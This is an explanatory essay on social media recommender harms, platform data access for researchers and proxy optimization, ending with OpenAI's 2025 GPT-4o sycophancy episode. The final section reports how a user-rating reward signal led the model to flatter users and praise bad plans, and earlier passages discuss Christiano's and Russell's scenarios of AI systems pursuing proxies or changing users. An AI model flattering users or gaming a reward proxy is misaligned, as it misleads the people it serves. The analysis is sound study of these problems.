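In each experiment, people felt slightly better without the platform. The results on polarization conflict, and the 2018 result now looks like the exception. The French data were roughly 7 to 17 times more likely if leaving had no effect on polarization than if it had one. American politics in the autumn of 2020 may also have been too intense for Facebook to make much difference. As Gauthier and colleagues note, people who left Facebook that year reported fewer net votes for Trump, but the effect missed the significance threshold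 the researchers had set in advance.

As with Meta's Project Mercury, participants' expectations may explain some of the improvement. Deactivating Facebook also removes far more than the ranking. People who switch to a chronological feed keep their groups and their relatives' photos, and they get the same posts in a different order, plus some they would otherwise have missed. Deactivation experiments therefore measure the effect of Facebook as a whole, which could easily differ from the effect of its ranking. In Gauthier's experiment, switching off X's ranking had no detectable effect on well-being, and the results imply that any improvement was at most about 0.03 standard deviations.

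### Wishing that nobody had it

Economists usually measure the value of a free product by asking people how much money they would accept to give it up. Social media is very valuable by this measure, and companies can reasonably cite that as evidence that users know their own interests. But the amount people ask for depends on whether everyone else keeps using the product.

In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2025), Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues reported experiments with American college students that used real money to encourage honest answers. On average, students wanted $59 to give up TikTok for four weeks if everyone else kept it, and $47 to give up Instagram. But users would have paid an average of $28 to have all students at their university, themselves included, off TikTok, and $10 to have them all off Instagram.

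A student with exactly the average answers for TikTok would be $59 worse off than she is now if she left alone, and $28 better off if everyone left. She is right to stay as long as the others stay, and the same is true of each of them. Much of the $59 comes from the disadvantage of being the one person who hasn't seen what everybody is talking about. TikTok's popularity created that disadvantage, so the $59 doesn't measure how much TikTok has improved her life.

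This is a different failure from lack of self-control. In Kleinberg's model, a user who expects to be worse off on an app doesn't open it. Here, a user with perfect self-control may still open it every evening because staying off it has become worse too. She would count as satisfied in a platform's retention data and in a survey on whether users wanted to keep their accounts.

The averages come from students, who may care more than most people about what their peers are watching. Students who have never seen a campus without Instagram would also find it hard to put a price on one. Some may have been expressing disapproval of other people's habits, much as Facebook users did when they rated posts "bad for the world". The trap also doesn't depend on the recommender, since a purely chronological Instagram that everyone used could still leave out anyone who quit.

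### Why the results differ

The apparent conflict over polarization comes partly from how much each study changed the feed. Uncivil posts made up only 3.2% of what people saw on Facebook, and the chronological feed removed 43% of them, or about 1.4 posts in every 100. Piccardi and colleagues pushed down roughly 10 posts in every 100, on a more political platform, and had excluded people who saw little politics. The studies define "uncivil" and "hostile" differently, but it isn't surprising that the much larger change had the detectable effect.

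The results also depend on when people are asked how they feel. Milli's participants described their feelings after each tweet, and Piccardi's answered questions in the feed itself. Both studies found clear effects on anger. Researchers who asked about mood days or weeks later found small effects or none. A feed might annoy people many times a day without making them measurably unhappier by the end of the month. Whether those moments matter in themselves, or only if they have a lasting effect, depends partly on what counts as welfare.

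The averages also don't show who is affected. If leaving Facebook improves well-being by 0.06 standard deviations on average, every user might feel slightly better, or 3% of users might improve greatly, by two standard deviations, while the rest stay the same. In Facebook's 2018 survey, about 3% of American users blamed the site for serious problems. To find out whether those people account for the average improvement, researchers would have to identify them before the experiment and recruit enough of them to study separately.

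## Disputes over researchers' access to platform data

Meta can find the people its apps harm most far more easily than academics can, because it constantly surveys users and can match their answers to what they saw and which version of the feed they had. Outside researchers have to rely on what platforms give them, what users share and what they can collect themselves. Platforms have restricted all three sources, sometimes for good reasons.

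To study how a feed affects people, researchers need the posts themselves and exposure records, which show who saw each post and for how long. Total view counts aren't enough, because 40 views of a violent video could come from 40 people or one. Researchers also need to know when the platform changed its ranking, information that readers of the 2020 election study lacked. The platform's own experiments matter because they cover far more users than any outsider could recruit.

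| Source of data | Posts | Who saw what | Ranking changes | Platform's experiments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scraping, or a platform's tool for public data | Public ones | View totals at most | No | No |
| Data donation | Those the volunteers saw | For volunteers only | By inference | No |
| Sock puppets | Those the accounts saw | For the accounts only | By inference | No |
| Vetted access under EU law | Public and private | In principle | In principle | In principle |
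| Leaks and lawsuits | Some | Some | Some | Some |

Scraping means using software to copy pages that anyone can view. Boutopoulou (2026) argues in *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access* that researchers need several of these methods at once because each solves a different problem. She was the lead author of a British taskforce's report on the subject.

### Facebook and the browser extensions

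In 2020 Laura Edelson, Damon McCoy and colleagues at New York University gave volunteers a browser extension called Ad Observer. It copied the adverts each volunteer saw on Facebook, along with Facebook's explanation for showing them to that person. The team put the political ones in a public database, the Ad Observatory. Facebook's own archive of political adverts left out most of the targeting information.

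That October, shortly before the presidential election, Facebook told the team to stop. In August 2021 it disabled the researchers' accounts, which also cut them off from the archive's data feed and from CrowdTangle, a Facebook tool for tracking public posts. Facebook said its terms forbid automated collection without permission, and that the extension gathered information about people who had never installed it. It also cited its 2019 privacy settlement with the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC).

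The complaint about consent was weaker than it sounded, because the people in question, as Facebook confirmed, were advertisers, whose names and pictures appear on the adverts they pay to show to strangers. Mozilla had reviewed the extension's code before recommending it, and found that it didn't collect personal posts or information about volunteers' friends. Facebook's better argument was that it prefers to ban all such extensions because it can't easily tell well-meaning ones from malicious ones, though in this case it knew who had built the extension.

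AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin nonprofit, ran a similar project on Instagram's feed. About 1,500 volunteers installed an extension that recorded which posts from a set of accounts appeared at the top of their feeds. In 2020 the group reported that photos of women in underwear or bikinis were 54% more likely to appear than their share of posts would suggest, while photos of food or landscapes were about 60% less likely. Those figures came from only a few dozen early volunteers, and Facebook called the study flawed.

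In May 2021 Facebook told AlgorithmWatch that the project broke Instagram's terms, and that it might also break European privacy law by collecting data from users who hadn't agreed to take part. AlgorithmWatch says that Facebook threatened a "more formal engagement" if the two sides couldn't agree. AlgorithmWatch ended the project in July and deleted the data. Facebook denied threatening to sue. Both accounts of the meeting could be accurate, since a nonprofit with a few dozen staff would understand how expensive a dispute with Facebook could be even without an explicit threat.

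### A dataset with half the country missing

Researchers can avoid this kind of trouble by using data that the company supplies, but then they have to trust the company's work. In 2018 the academics Gary King and Nathaniel Persily founded Social Science One so that scholars could study Facebook's data without Facebook approving their conclusions. The main dataset did not come out until February 2020. It covered about 38 million web links and included counts of how many users had viewed, clicked and shared each one.

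Privacy concerns caused part of the delay. Facebook added random noise to the counts so that nobody could work out whether a particular person had clicked on a particular link. Suppose the noise typically moves a count by 2,000 views in either direction. That hardly matters for a link with 5 million views, but it is larger than the count itself for a link that 1,500 teenagers saw. The noise therefore makes small groups the hardest to study, and a recommender may do most of its damage to them.

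A worse problem, caused by accident, came to light in 2021. Fabio Giglietto of the University of Urbino compared the dataset with a report Facebook had just published on its most viewed content, and found that the numbers didn't match. Facebook admitted that it had left out of the dataset American users whose political leaning it couldn't infer, who made up about half of its US users. It apologized and blamed a technical error.

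Hypothetically, if politically committed users got 6% of their links from untrustworthy sites and an equally large group of other users got 2%, the true figure would be 4%, but the dataset would give 6%. Such an error would make Facebook look worse, which is some evidence that it was unintentional. Researchers had been using the data for a year and a half, and Giglietto could catch the error only because Facebook had happened to publish something to check it against.

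### Twitter's prices, X's lawsuit and the end of CrowdTangle

For years Twitter was the easiest platform to study. Academics could download large numbers of tweets for free through its application programming interface (API), which lets software request data directly. In February 2023, a few months after Elon Musk bought Twitter, the company announced that it would end free access. Musk said that scammers running bots were abusing the free service. AI companies were also collecting posts in bulk, and Twitter wanted to charge for the data.

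These were real problems, but Twitter could have kept giving academics free access after checking their identity and purpose, as it had before. Instead, its largest packages started at about $42,000 a month, more than most research groups could afford. Later that year, a survey by the Coalition for Independent Technology Research found more than 100 studies of the platform that researchers had cancelled, paused or moved elsewhere.

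In July 2023 X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group that had published reports on hate speech on the platform and urged advertisers to take notice. X alleged that CCDH had scraped its site, used someone else's login to a commercial monitoring service, and cherry-picked posts to make the platform look worse than it was. The company sought compensation for tens of millions of dollars in lost advertising.

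Critics may fairly question how CCDH, an advocacy group, chooses its examples. But X didn't sue for defamation, which would have required it to prove that the reports were false. Judge Charles Breyer dismissed the case in March 2024, writing that it was "about punishing the Defendants for their speech." He noted that X's losses came from advertisers reading the reports, not from the scraping. The ruling, which X appealed, protects a researcher whose findings cost a platform money, but it doesn't establish a general right to scrape.

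Meta's CrowdTangle let thousands of journalists and researchers see which public posts on Facebook and Instagram got the most likes, comments and shares. In 2020 the journalist Kevin Roose began publishing a daily list of the ten best-performing links on American Facebook pages, and right-wing commentators usually dominated it. Facebook objected, fairly, that engagement was a poor measure of what most people saw, although the company itself ranked its feed by predicted engagement.

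Facebook responded in August 2021 by publishing the widely viewed content report that Giglietto used. The New York Times then revealed that Facebook had shelved an earlier edition, in which the most viewed link was a news story about a doctor who had died after a Covid vaccination.

Meta closed CrowdTangle on 14 August 2024 and offered the Meta Content Library in its place. The new tool adds an important measure, the number of times people viewed a post, but neither tool records which users saw it. Meta limited access to academics and nonprofits, which excluded most newsrooms. Researchers had to apply through the University of Michigan and do much of their work inside a secure environment. Meta said that CrowdTangle gave an incomplete picture and didn't meet new European requirements. Researchers had asked the company to keep CrowdTangle running until after the American election that November.

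### Cambridge Analytica and the case for privacy

The strongest reason to deny academics access to platform data is that one of them caused Facebook's worst privacy scandal. In 2014 Aleksandr Kogan, a psychologist at the University of Cambridge, collected data with a personality quiz that he presented as research. About 270,000 people installed the app. Facebook's rules at the time also let apps take data about users' friends, who had not agreed to it, so Kogan got information from up to 87 million profiles. He passed data to Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm whose clients included Donald Trump's 2016 campaign.

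The scandal became a worldwide story in 2018, and Facebook paid $5 billion to settle with the FTC the following year. It was still costing the company money in 2026. ETV Bharat's *New Mexico Jury Finds Facebook Liable For Deceiving Users About Privacy Protections* (2026) reports that on 25 September a jury found Facebook had deceived people about how it protected their data and about its investigations of outside apps. In October Judge Francis Mathew ordered Meta to pay $25 billion. He wrote that Facebook had promised users control over their data and that "This was false," according to AP's *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion for deceiving users*.

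The jury counted more than 43 million violations in a state of about 2 million people because it treated each of a series of misleading statements as deceiving every resident, including those who didn't use Facebook. The award comes to about $570 per violation, below the $5,000 that state law allowed. Meta had argued for a total of no more than $3.4 billion. La Nación's *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion over Cambridge Analytica breach* quotes Meta's lawyer, who objected that the jury did not find that any New Mexican had heard the statements or suffered from them. Meta plans to appeal.

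A cautious lawyer at Meta could take this as a reason never to give academics access to user data again. Exposure records are also more revealing than anything in Kogan's quiz, because what someone lingers on can indicate an illness, a sexuality or a pregnancy. Removing names doesn't solve this. In 2006 AOL released the searches of about 650,000 users for research, with numbers in place of names, and reporters identified one of them within days from her searches.

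But the jury punished Facebook for misleading people, not for allowing research. Facebook had also given Kogan's app its data without checking his purpose. It did not keep the data on a secure machine or find out afterwards where it had gone. A system with those safeguards would have been much harder to abuse.

The FTC made a similar point during the dispute over Ad Observer. Two days after Facebook disabled the NYU researchers' accounts, Samuel Levine, the acting head of the FTC's consumer protection bureau, wrote to Zuckerberg that the 2019 settlement didn't stop Facebook from making exceptions for good-faith research in the public interest. By then, a Facebook spokesman had told Wired that the settlement hadn't forced the company to disable the accounts.

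Governments already let researchers use sensitive records under supervision. In France, a committee considers nearly 750 requests a year for access to 579 sources of administrative data, according to Alliancy's *DSA, EHDS*. *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026) summarizes a talk in which Katrin Weller of the German research institute GESIS said that platforms had called their data too sensitive for researchers while regularly selling such data to customers.

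### What Article 40 promises

The EU tried to settle these disputes with Article 40 of the DSA, the law under which the European Commission has also challenged TikTok's and Meta's designs. Article 40 gives researchers two kinds of access to data from platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU.

Since 2023, researchers have been able to ask a platform directly for data that is already public on its site, and the platform must provide it without undue delay. The researchers must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, protect the data and use it to study "systemic risks" in the EU. These risks include harm to elections, fundamental rights, minors and people's mental well-being, so the effects of a recommender fall within them.

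Non-public data requires approval from a regulator, and a researcher who gets it becomes a vetted researcher. The delegated act, a supplementary law that the Commission adopted in July 2025, set out the procedure, and applications opened on 28 October that year. The process works like this:

1. The researcher applies to the digital services regulator in her own country or in the country where the platform has its EU base. A home regulator can give only a preliminary opinion.
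2. The regulator in the platform's country decides. She must show that she belongs to a research organization, that she needs the data she is asking for and no more, and that she can keep it secure. She must also promise to publish her results free of charge.
3. If she passes, the regulator sends the platform a "reasoned request", which obliges it to provide the data.
4. The platform has 15 days to ask for changes, and it can do so on only two grounds. Either it doesn't have the data, or handing the data over would seriously weaken the security of its service or the protection of confidential information, especially trade secrets. It has to suggest an alternative.
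5. The regulator rules on the objection. The two sides can also try mediation.

Matheson's *Article 40(4) Of The Digital Services Act*, a law firm's guide, adds that a platform can also challenge the whole request in the Irish courts, and that the regulator can withdraw access if a researcher stops meeting the conditions. The courts are Irish because most of the big platforms have their EU base in Ireland. In its *Researcher survey report* (2025), the Irish regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, said it was responsible for 15 of the 25 services then covered. This medium-sized agency therefore decides most of what European academics can learn about Facebook, Instagram, YouTube, TikTok and X.

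### X's fine and the fight over public data

Researchers' access to data has been disputed even when the data is public. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, the first fine under the Digital Services Act, including €40 million for obstructing researchers. The next month, Republicans on a US House of Representatives committee made the Commission's reasons public, presenting them as proof of European censorship.

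Marsh and Seiling (2026) examined the document in *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40*. For five months after the rule took effect, X had no process for assessing researchers' applications and granted none. It later had three employees working on them part-time. X would ask applicants for more information on one point and then reject them on another. In May 2024, its acceptance rate was 4.7%.

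X gave legal reasons for many of its refusals. It turned down applicants outside the EU, citing data protection. It also read the requirement that data serve "solely" to study risks in the EU so strictly that a project on election interference in several countries could be refused because some of the posts concerned places outside Europe. The Commission rejected both arguments. It also decided that a platform can't require applicants for public data to belong to an institution, or steer them to a paid service. The access X offered was equivalent to a package anyone could buy for $5,000 a month, so it is hard to believe that privacy was the main obstacle.

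The Commission also clarified that researchers who meet the conditions may scrape public data without asking, and that a platform can't use its terms to forbid it, according to *Digital Services Act*, an article on the German news site netzpolitik.org. The article also reports that the Commission considers a wait of more than two months an undue delay. If these principles had applied to AlgorithmWatch in 2021, Facebook's complaint based on its terms would have been much weaker, although a volunteer's personalized feed isn't clearly "public" data.

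On 15 July 2026 the Commission accepted X's plan to comply. X promised to change its terms to let eligible researchers scrape data, process applications faster, and provide free API access in generous volumes. Samuel (2026), in *X's Data Access Remedies*, questions how much this will achieve, because the Commission disclosed few details and X may have mainly wanted to avoid daily penalties.

Researchers can also sue. In February 2026 a Berlin court ordered X to give Democracy Reporting International, a nonprofit, free access to public data until 30 June so that it could study the Hungarian election. The group had lost an earlier case about a German election because the court thought it had waited too long. Alvarado Rincón, Ruf and Bering (2026), in *How Researchers Won a Legal Fight to Access X's Data*, take the ruling to mean that researchers can enforce a right to public data in their own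 country's courts. They were involved in the case, so they have an interest in reading it broadly. The win was still practical and quick, which matters because election data loses much of its value if it arrives a year later.

In October 2025 the Commission had also announced preliminary findings that Meta and TikTok had made public data burdensome to request and had left researchers with partial or unreliable results. Meta disputed the finding and pointed to changes it had already made. TikTok replied that loosening its safeguards could bring the DSA into conflict with the EU's privacy law, and asked regulators to explain how to satisfy both.

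A high approval rate doesn't guarantee useful access. TikTok has approved about three-quarters of applications, while X has rejected about the same share, according to another of Bruns's conference reports. But *If at first you don't succeed* (Goanta and Iamnitchi, 2026) describes TikTok's research API as "mysteriously incomplete and buggy." A researcher with access to TikTok's data may not realize that posts are missing, and could publish a wrong result with more confidence than someone who got no data.

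### Vetted access, a year on

By 19 May 2026 regulators had received 49 applications for non-public data, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). Most concerned social media. In mid-September, almost eleven months after applications opened, Weller said that regulators had not yet approved any. Researchers had therefore obtained no data through vetted access by then, and none of the findings in the earlier sections came from it.

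Goanta and Iamnitchi applied on the day the portal opened, and they have described how their application failed. They wanted to know whether hidden payments to influencers and political livestreams had helped candidates on TikTok in Romania's 2024 presidential election. They asked for public posts that TikTok's API didn't reliably supply, and for non-public material such as user reports, records of posts shared outside the app, and internal enforcement guidelines. About 80 working days after they applied, Coimisiún na Meán turned them down on five of its seven conditions.

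One of these was proof that they belonged to a research organization. They were full-time staff at two Dutch universities, but they had submitted documents in a language the Irish regulator doesn't accept. They also hadn't justified in enough detail the data and time periods they requested, or shown that they could keep the data secure.

They blame themselves more than the regulator. They had treated the application like a bid for a research grant, when it is a request for a legal order that TikTok could challenge in court, and they now advise applicants to involve their university's lawyers and security officers from the start. Data this sensitive justifies strict checks, but a small university with no specialist lawyers would probably do worse than these three researchers, two of whom had taken part in a pilot of the procedure. Goanta and Iamnitchi partly acknowledge this drawback.

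The regulators deserve some patience, since they had never done this before, and an approval that a court overturned would help nobody. But a year is a long delay, because a platform may replace a ranking system before the researcher who applied to study it receives the data. X's weights, for example, changed within a few months in 2026.

### America's visa bans

In the United States, no federal law gives researchers comparable access. Senators from both parties have reintroduced the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, which they first proposed in 2021. Under the original version, the National Science Foundation would have approved research projects, and platforms would have had to supply the data. It would also have protected researchers from lawsuits for responsibly collecting public information.

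Auditors who break a platform's terms have some protection from prosecution but much less from lawsuits. Sandvig and other academics challenged a federal computer-crime law because their tests for discrimination required fake accounts. In 2020 the judge concluded that merely breaking a public website's terms doesn't violate the law. A platform can still ban auditors or sue them for breach of contract, and even a researcher who wins can spend years on the case.

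On 23 December 2025 the US State Department barred five European critics of the platforms from entering the country. They were Thierry Breton, a former EU commissioner who helped create the DSA; Imran Ahmed, CCDH's chief executive; Clare Melford of the Global Disinformation Index; and Josephine Ballon and Anna-Lena von Hodenberg, who run HateAid, a German group that supports victims of online abuse. Secretary of State Marco Rubio accused them of organized efforts to make American platforms censor American viewpoints.

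The administration's concern has some basis. European rules do affect what American companies allow, and CCDH and the Global Disinformation Index go well beyond collecting data by trying to influence where advertisers spend their money. But excluding people from a country for what they publish is hard to reconcile with defending free speech. It also gives foreign academics who study hate speech on X a reason to choose another subject, even if they have never campaigned for anything.

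Ahmed was a lawful permanent resident living in Washington with his American family, so the decision put him at risk of deportation. He sued, and on 25 December a federal judge temporarily barred the government from detaining or deporting him. The other four did not live in America and had much less chance of getting an American court to hear them.

Britain has taken some steps towards its own access law. A 2025 act gave ministers the power to create a data access system for researchers who study online safety, but they haven't set one up. Gardener (2026) summarizes the British taskforce's final report in *Taskforce publishes final report on improving access to social media data*. The taskforce found that researchers still face significant barriers. According to Boutopoulou, the report recommends clearer guidance on scraping, then a legal safe harbour for scraping, and eventually an independent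 body that would pass platform data to researchers.

### Whether vetted access can reach the experiments

Vetted access would add most if it reached A/B test results and the goals that a platform's engineers work towards, records that outsiders have never been able to produce. The law seems to cover test results. The preamble to the delegated act lists them as an example of what researchers may request, and Victor Alamercery of the European Commission told a Paris conference in November 2026 that vetted access covers the results of algorithm tests and individuals' exposure to content. "These are data that have never been accessible to researchers in the past," he said, according to Alliancy.

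A researcher with access to a platform's ranking tests could see how the company resolved conflicts between engagement and what users said they wanted, without relying on a handful of leaked memos. For example, she might get the results of 200 tests that recorded both time spent and answers to a satisfaction survey, and find that time spent rose and satisfaction fell in 40 of them, and that the platform launched 30 of those 40 changes. She still wouldn't know about harms that the platform never measured or that took longer than a test to appear.

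A regulator can approve access only to data that is necessary for a stated purpose, so a request for every ranking test would risk rejection as disproportionate. To request a particular test, a researcher has to know that it took place, and people outside the company don't know which experiments it ran. Platforms are supposed to publish catalogues of the data they hold, but Weller found the existing ones "underdeveloped and highly superficial." Haugen's documents and the court files may be useful as a guide to what exists.

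The platform could then object that its test results are trade secrets. The objection would have some merit, because a competitor could learn a lot from seeing whether each change raised watch time. Since the platform must propose an alternative, a regulator could let the researcher study the results on a secure computer and publish only totals. No request had reached that stage by September, so nobody knows yet how far regulators or the Irish courts will accept the objection.

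Ranking objectives are harder to obtain. A good lawyer could probably establish that the weights in a ranking formula count as data, since they are numbers. But the most revealing evidence about Facebook's objective was the staff memo in which Anna Stepanov ruled out any fix that lowered MSI too much. The DSA doesn't define "data". Annabell (2026), in *Regulating a floating signifier*, argues that platforms exploit this by reading the word narrowly to mean aggregated, anonymous datasets that they have prepared in advance. Under that reading, researchers could not use the DSA to obtain a memo, even one that explained the dataset.

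Regulators have more power than researchers to obtain platform data. *Digital Services Act* (Peers, 2026), a legal overview, says the largest platforms have a separate duty to explain their algorithms to regulators. In Britain, Meta, TikTok and X went to court to resist demands from the regulator Ofcom for figures that included how many users had been exposed to harmful content. X said complying would cost millions of pounds. The High Court ruled against all three on 30 October 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Meta, TikTok, X lose legal challenge against British watchdog*. The exposure figures would fill the biggest gap in Meta's prevalence metric, which counts views rather than people, but the ruling gives academics no right to see them. The auditor of Meta's settlement with the American states will have even wider access, but its reports will apparently stay confidential.

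Researchers who get the data will also have to check it, because under Article 40 the platform still extracts the records, as Facebook did for Social Science One. Alamercery acknowledged this problem and suggested comparing the records with advertising archives, transparency reports and court documents. Scraped posts and donated feeds would be a better check on exposure data, because the platform doesn't prepare them. A comparison might show, for example, that a volunteer's browser extension recorded 90 diet videos on a day when the platform's records listed 12.

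## Whether machine proxy optimization is easier to expose than human gaming

Much of the damaging evidence about feeds concerns managers, such as Anna Stepanov's memo ruling out fixes that would reduce Facebook's MSI too much. A sceptic could reasonably say that this is an ordinary case of a business putting traffic first and has little to do with machines.

### Whose failure it was

The computer scientist Stuart Russell puts much more of the blame on the algorithm. The forum post *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing* quotes a passage from his book *Human Compatible* in which he argues that a system built to maximize clicks will find what users like and also change them to make them easier to predict. Since people with extreme political views tend to be easier to predict, Russell expects the system to make users more extreme, and he lists the resurgence of fascism among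 the consequences.

The poster accepts that a sophisticated enough system could change what people want to make them more predictable, but doubts that current ones do. Changing what people want is hard, and any gain in predictability would probably be tiny compared with the gain from showing them things they already like. One reply notes that Facebook had at least experimented with reinforcement learning for its notifications, which could reward a system for influencing what users do later. The experiment on X is the best evidence so far that a feed can shift political opinions, but nobody has shown that the shift made users easier to predict, so Russell's claim about deployed systems is still unproven.

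In *What are you optimizing for?*, Stray, Vendrov and colleagues (2021) treat recommenders as a case of the alignment problem, the problem of getting an AI system to act on the values of the people it is supposed to serve. Their earliest example is clickbait, which the companies didn't want either, so the companies collected labelled examples and trained models to demote it. Stray and colleagues object that this approach is always reactive. Each fix can also create a problem that is harder to measure, as when optimizing for time spent instead of clicks reduces clickbait but increases addiction.

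*Aligned with Whom?* (Korinek and Balwit, 2022) draws a distinction that helps assign blame. A system is directly aligned if it pursues its operator's goals, and socially aligned if it also takes account of everyone else it affects. In the paper's example, an operator called Mark builds a recommender to maximize engagement, finds out that it greatly increases polarization, and carries on. On this view the failure is Mark's, and better engineering wouldn't have prevented it, because the system did exactly what he wanted.

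Facebook's history with MSI includes both kinds of failure. When Facebook lost daily users in India in 2018 because of the metric, it changed the mix within months. In early 2019, according to Metz, the ranking team concluded that optimizing for MSI was no longer a good way to increase visits. In both cases the metric was failing the company, which noticed quickly and adjusted. By then, political parties and Facebook's own researchers were also complaining about negativity, but that problem hurt other people, and Facebook took much longer to act on it. The choice of the first set of weights looks like a mistake that Facebook then left in place, more as a business decision. *Age of the machines* (Jarvis, 2022) quotes Frances Haugen as saying that Facebook didn't set out to reward extreme posts but made "a whole bunch of individual choices for business reasons."

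Others doubt that there was much of a failure. In Computing's *Social media*, a researcher named Thorburn says that many people, though not all, prefer engagement-based feeds to chronological ones in certain contexts, such as academic Twitter. This is a good reason to think the gap between engagement and welfare is smaller than critics suggest. Some gap remains, though, because Facebook's users condemned some of the posts that brought them back.

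The alignment researcher Paul Christiano's 2019 essay *What failure looks like* describes how the company's motives and the machine's power might combine. It starts from the difference between goals that are easy to measure and goals that aren't. Police can reduce reported crimes or actually prevent crime, and an adviser can persuade someone or help her find out what is true. Institutions already tend to pursue the easily measured version. Christiano expects machine learning to widen the gap, because it can try a huge number of strategies and keep whichever improves the measurement. He expects people to correct the proxies until the systems become too complicated to correct, and he thinks there may never be a moment when everybody agrees that something has gone wrong.

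If Christiano is right, managers who choose an easy metric and software that pursues it very effectively are parts of the same failure, and there is little point in deciding which to blame. But *Critiquing "What failure looks like"* notes that the scenario needs the difference between easy and hard goals to be much larger for machine learning than for human institutions, and questions whether the scenario is likely enough to worry about. Feeds are weak evidence either way. Companies optimized what they could measure, as Christiano would expect, but they also kept correcting those metrics, and the public noticed the harms.

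### False figures and accurate ones

Suppose the chief of Christiano's police force promises to cut burglaries by 10%, and officers start recording some of them as lost property. Something similar happened at the American bank Wells Fargo, which regulators fined in 2016 because staff with sales targets may have opened as many as two million accounts that customers hadn't asked for.

An officer who does this has to record something he knows is false, and his supervisor probably has to ignore it. Both have a strong reason to keep quiet, but every colleague who knows is a potential witness. A feed can go wrong without anyone lying. When Facebook counted an insulting comment as a meaningful interaction, the count was correct, because somebody had written the comment. Staff could therefore discuss the problem openly and in writing, which people who falsify figures don't usually do. One wrote in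 a November 2018 memo, which Metz quotes, that Facebook could "keep feeding users fast-food" but that this would work only for so long.

Auditing for false figures does not expose a harmful metric that is reported accurately. Someone could have checked every number in Facebook's reports on MSI and found them all correct without learning whether the metric was good for users. Honesty became an issue only when the company described its findings to outsiders, so Haugen's lawyers and the state of New Mexico concentrated on its public statements.

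Falsification also damages the record, because once a burglary is filed as "lost property", the file no longer shows that it happened. Platforms keep the ranking weights, their test results and a log of what each user saw, and a court can demand these years later. The logs can't show how much anyone benefited from a session, but nobody has altered them to meet a target.

The greatest advantage of investigating a machine is that an investigator can reproduce its behaviour on demand, whereas she can't ask police officers to misrecord a burglary while she watches. She can run a feed as often as she likes, and the researchers who cloned TikTok accounts could even give several copies the same history and vary one action. However, she can do this only with the current version.

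Human gaming of figures is sometimes easier to expose than a recommender system's proxy optimization because outsiders all see the same output. A police force publishes one set of crime statistics, and a burgled householder can ask how officers recorded her case. Wells Fargo's customers could find accounts in their names that they had never opened. An Instagram user, by contrast, sees only her own feed and doesn't know what it left out or whether her neighbour's is similar.

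The largest difference is whether anyone measures the true goal. Many governments survey the public about crimes they have suffered, including unreported ones, so a researcher can compare the answers with police figures. If burglaries fall by 10% in the police figures but not in the survey, the police have to explain the gap. For feeds, the nearest equivalents are the companies' private surveys and a few experiments in which people gave up an app. When these conflict with watch time, a company can reply, with some justification, that each is an imperfect measure of what users want.

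A feed's behaviour is easier to expose than an officer's, but its harm is harder to establish. Finding out what managers knew is about as hard in both cases, because it depends on people and their documents.

### How long disclosure took

Four of Meta's internal findings have dates clear enough to compare:

| Internal finding | Staff had it | Public learned of it | Delay | Route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
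| European parties blamed MSI for negative campaigning | April 2019 | Autumn 2021 | About 2½ years | Haugen's leak |
| Over a third of teen girls often felt worse about their looks because of Instagram posts | April 2020 | Autumn 2021 | About 1½ years | Haugen's leak |
| About half of Instagram users had a bad experience in the past week | 2021 | November 2023 | About 2 years | Arturo Béjar's Senate testimony |
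| People felt better after a week off Facebook (Project Mercury) | 2020 | November 2025 | 5 to 6 years | Court filing |

The delays would be longer if measured from other reasonable starting points, such as Facebook's memo on BuzzFeed from November 2018 or Instagram's slide about body image from 2019. They would be longer still if measured from when the harm began.

In every row, the finding came out through an insider or a court. Outside researchers knew what to ask but couldn't get an answer. In July 2021, Stray and colleagues described MSI as an explicit proxy for well-being and noted that nobody had published information on its outcomes. By then, Facebook had been writing memos about those outcomes for nearly three years. Disclosure was also limited for the paper itself, because an employer had withheld two authors' names from earlier versions.

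The table leaves out findings that nobody has disclosed, so it probably makes the typical delay look too short. Suppose a company made ten worrying findings in early 2020. By late 2026, four have come out, after an average of three years, and six are still secret. A table of the four would suggest that the public usually waits about three years, but the median wait for all ten is already more than six years, and the rest may never come out. Dating the four disclosures more accurately would not correct this.

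The table also leaves out findings that a company published promptly or acted on at once, and harms that nobody at the company studied. It therefore shows that delays of several years happen, but not how often.

The Wells Fargo case can't show whether human gaming is exposed faster or slower than machine proxy optimization either. The bank had been dismissing staff over its accounts since 2011, five years before the fine, and the Los Angeles Times reported on the sales pressure in 2013. Those delays are in roughly the same range as the delay for Meta's findings, and people know about the case only because it was exposed.

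### GPT-4o's flattery

In April 2025, a different kind of proxy failure came to light within days. OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and the new version was sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains in unusual detail how this happened.

OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes responses, several reward signals rate them, and training makes highly rated responses more likely. Each signal has a weight, much like the predicted actions in a ranking score. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

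Suppose, with invented numbers, that a user describes a bad business plan. The main signal gives 0.8 to a response that explains the problem and 0.5 to one that praises the plan. The signal from the buttons gives the criticism 0.5 and the praise 0.9. If the button signal is added with a weight of 0.5, the criticism scores higher, by 1.05 to 0.95. With a weight of 1, the praise scores higher, by 1.4 to 1.3.

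Before releasing the update on 24 and 25 April, OpenAI let a small number of users try the model and looked at their ratings, their preferences between responses and their patterns of use. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but the users seemed to like it, and the company, which had no test for sycophancy, decided to trust them. By Sunday the 27th it saw that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. Goldman (2025) reports in *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up* that Sam Altman, the chief executive, called the model "too sycophantic and annoying."

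ChatGPT's flattery was exposed much faster than anything at Facebook. The update reached everyone within two days, so users could compare their experiences, and they had used a less flattering version the week before. Anyone who doubted the complaints could test them by typing in a terrible idea. Most importantly, a reader could tell from one screenshot that ChatGPT had praised an absurd plan, without knowing how the user's life went afterwards, whereas no single post on an Instagram feed shows that the feed is making somebody miserable.

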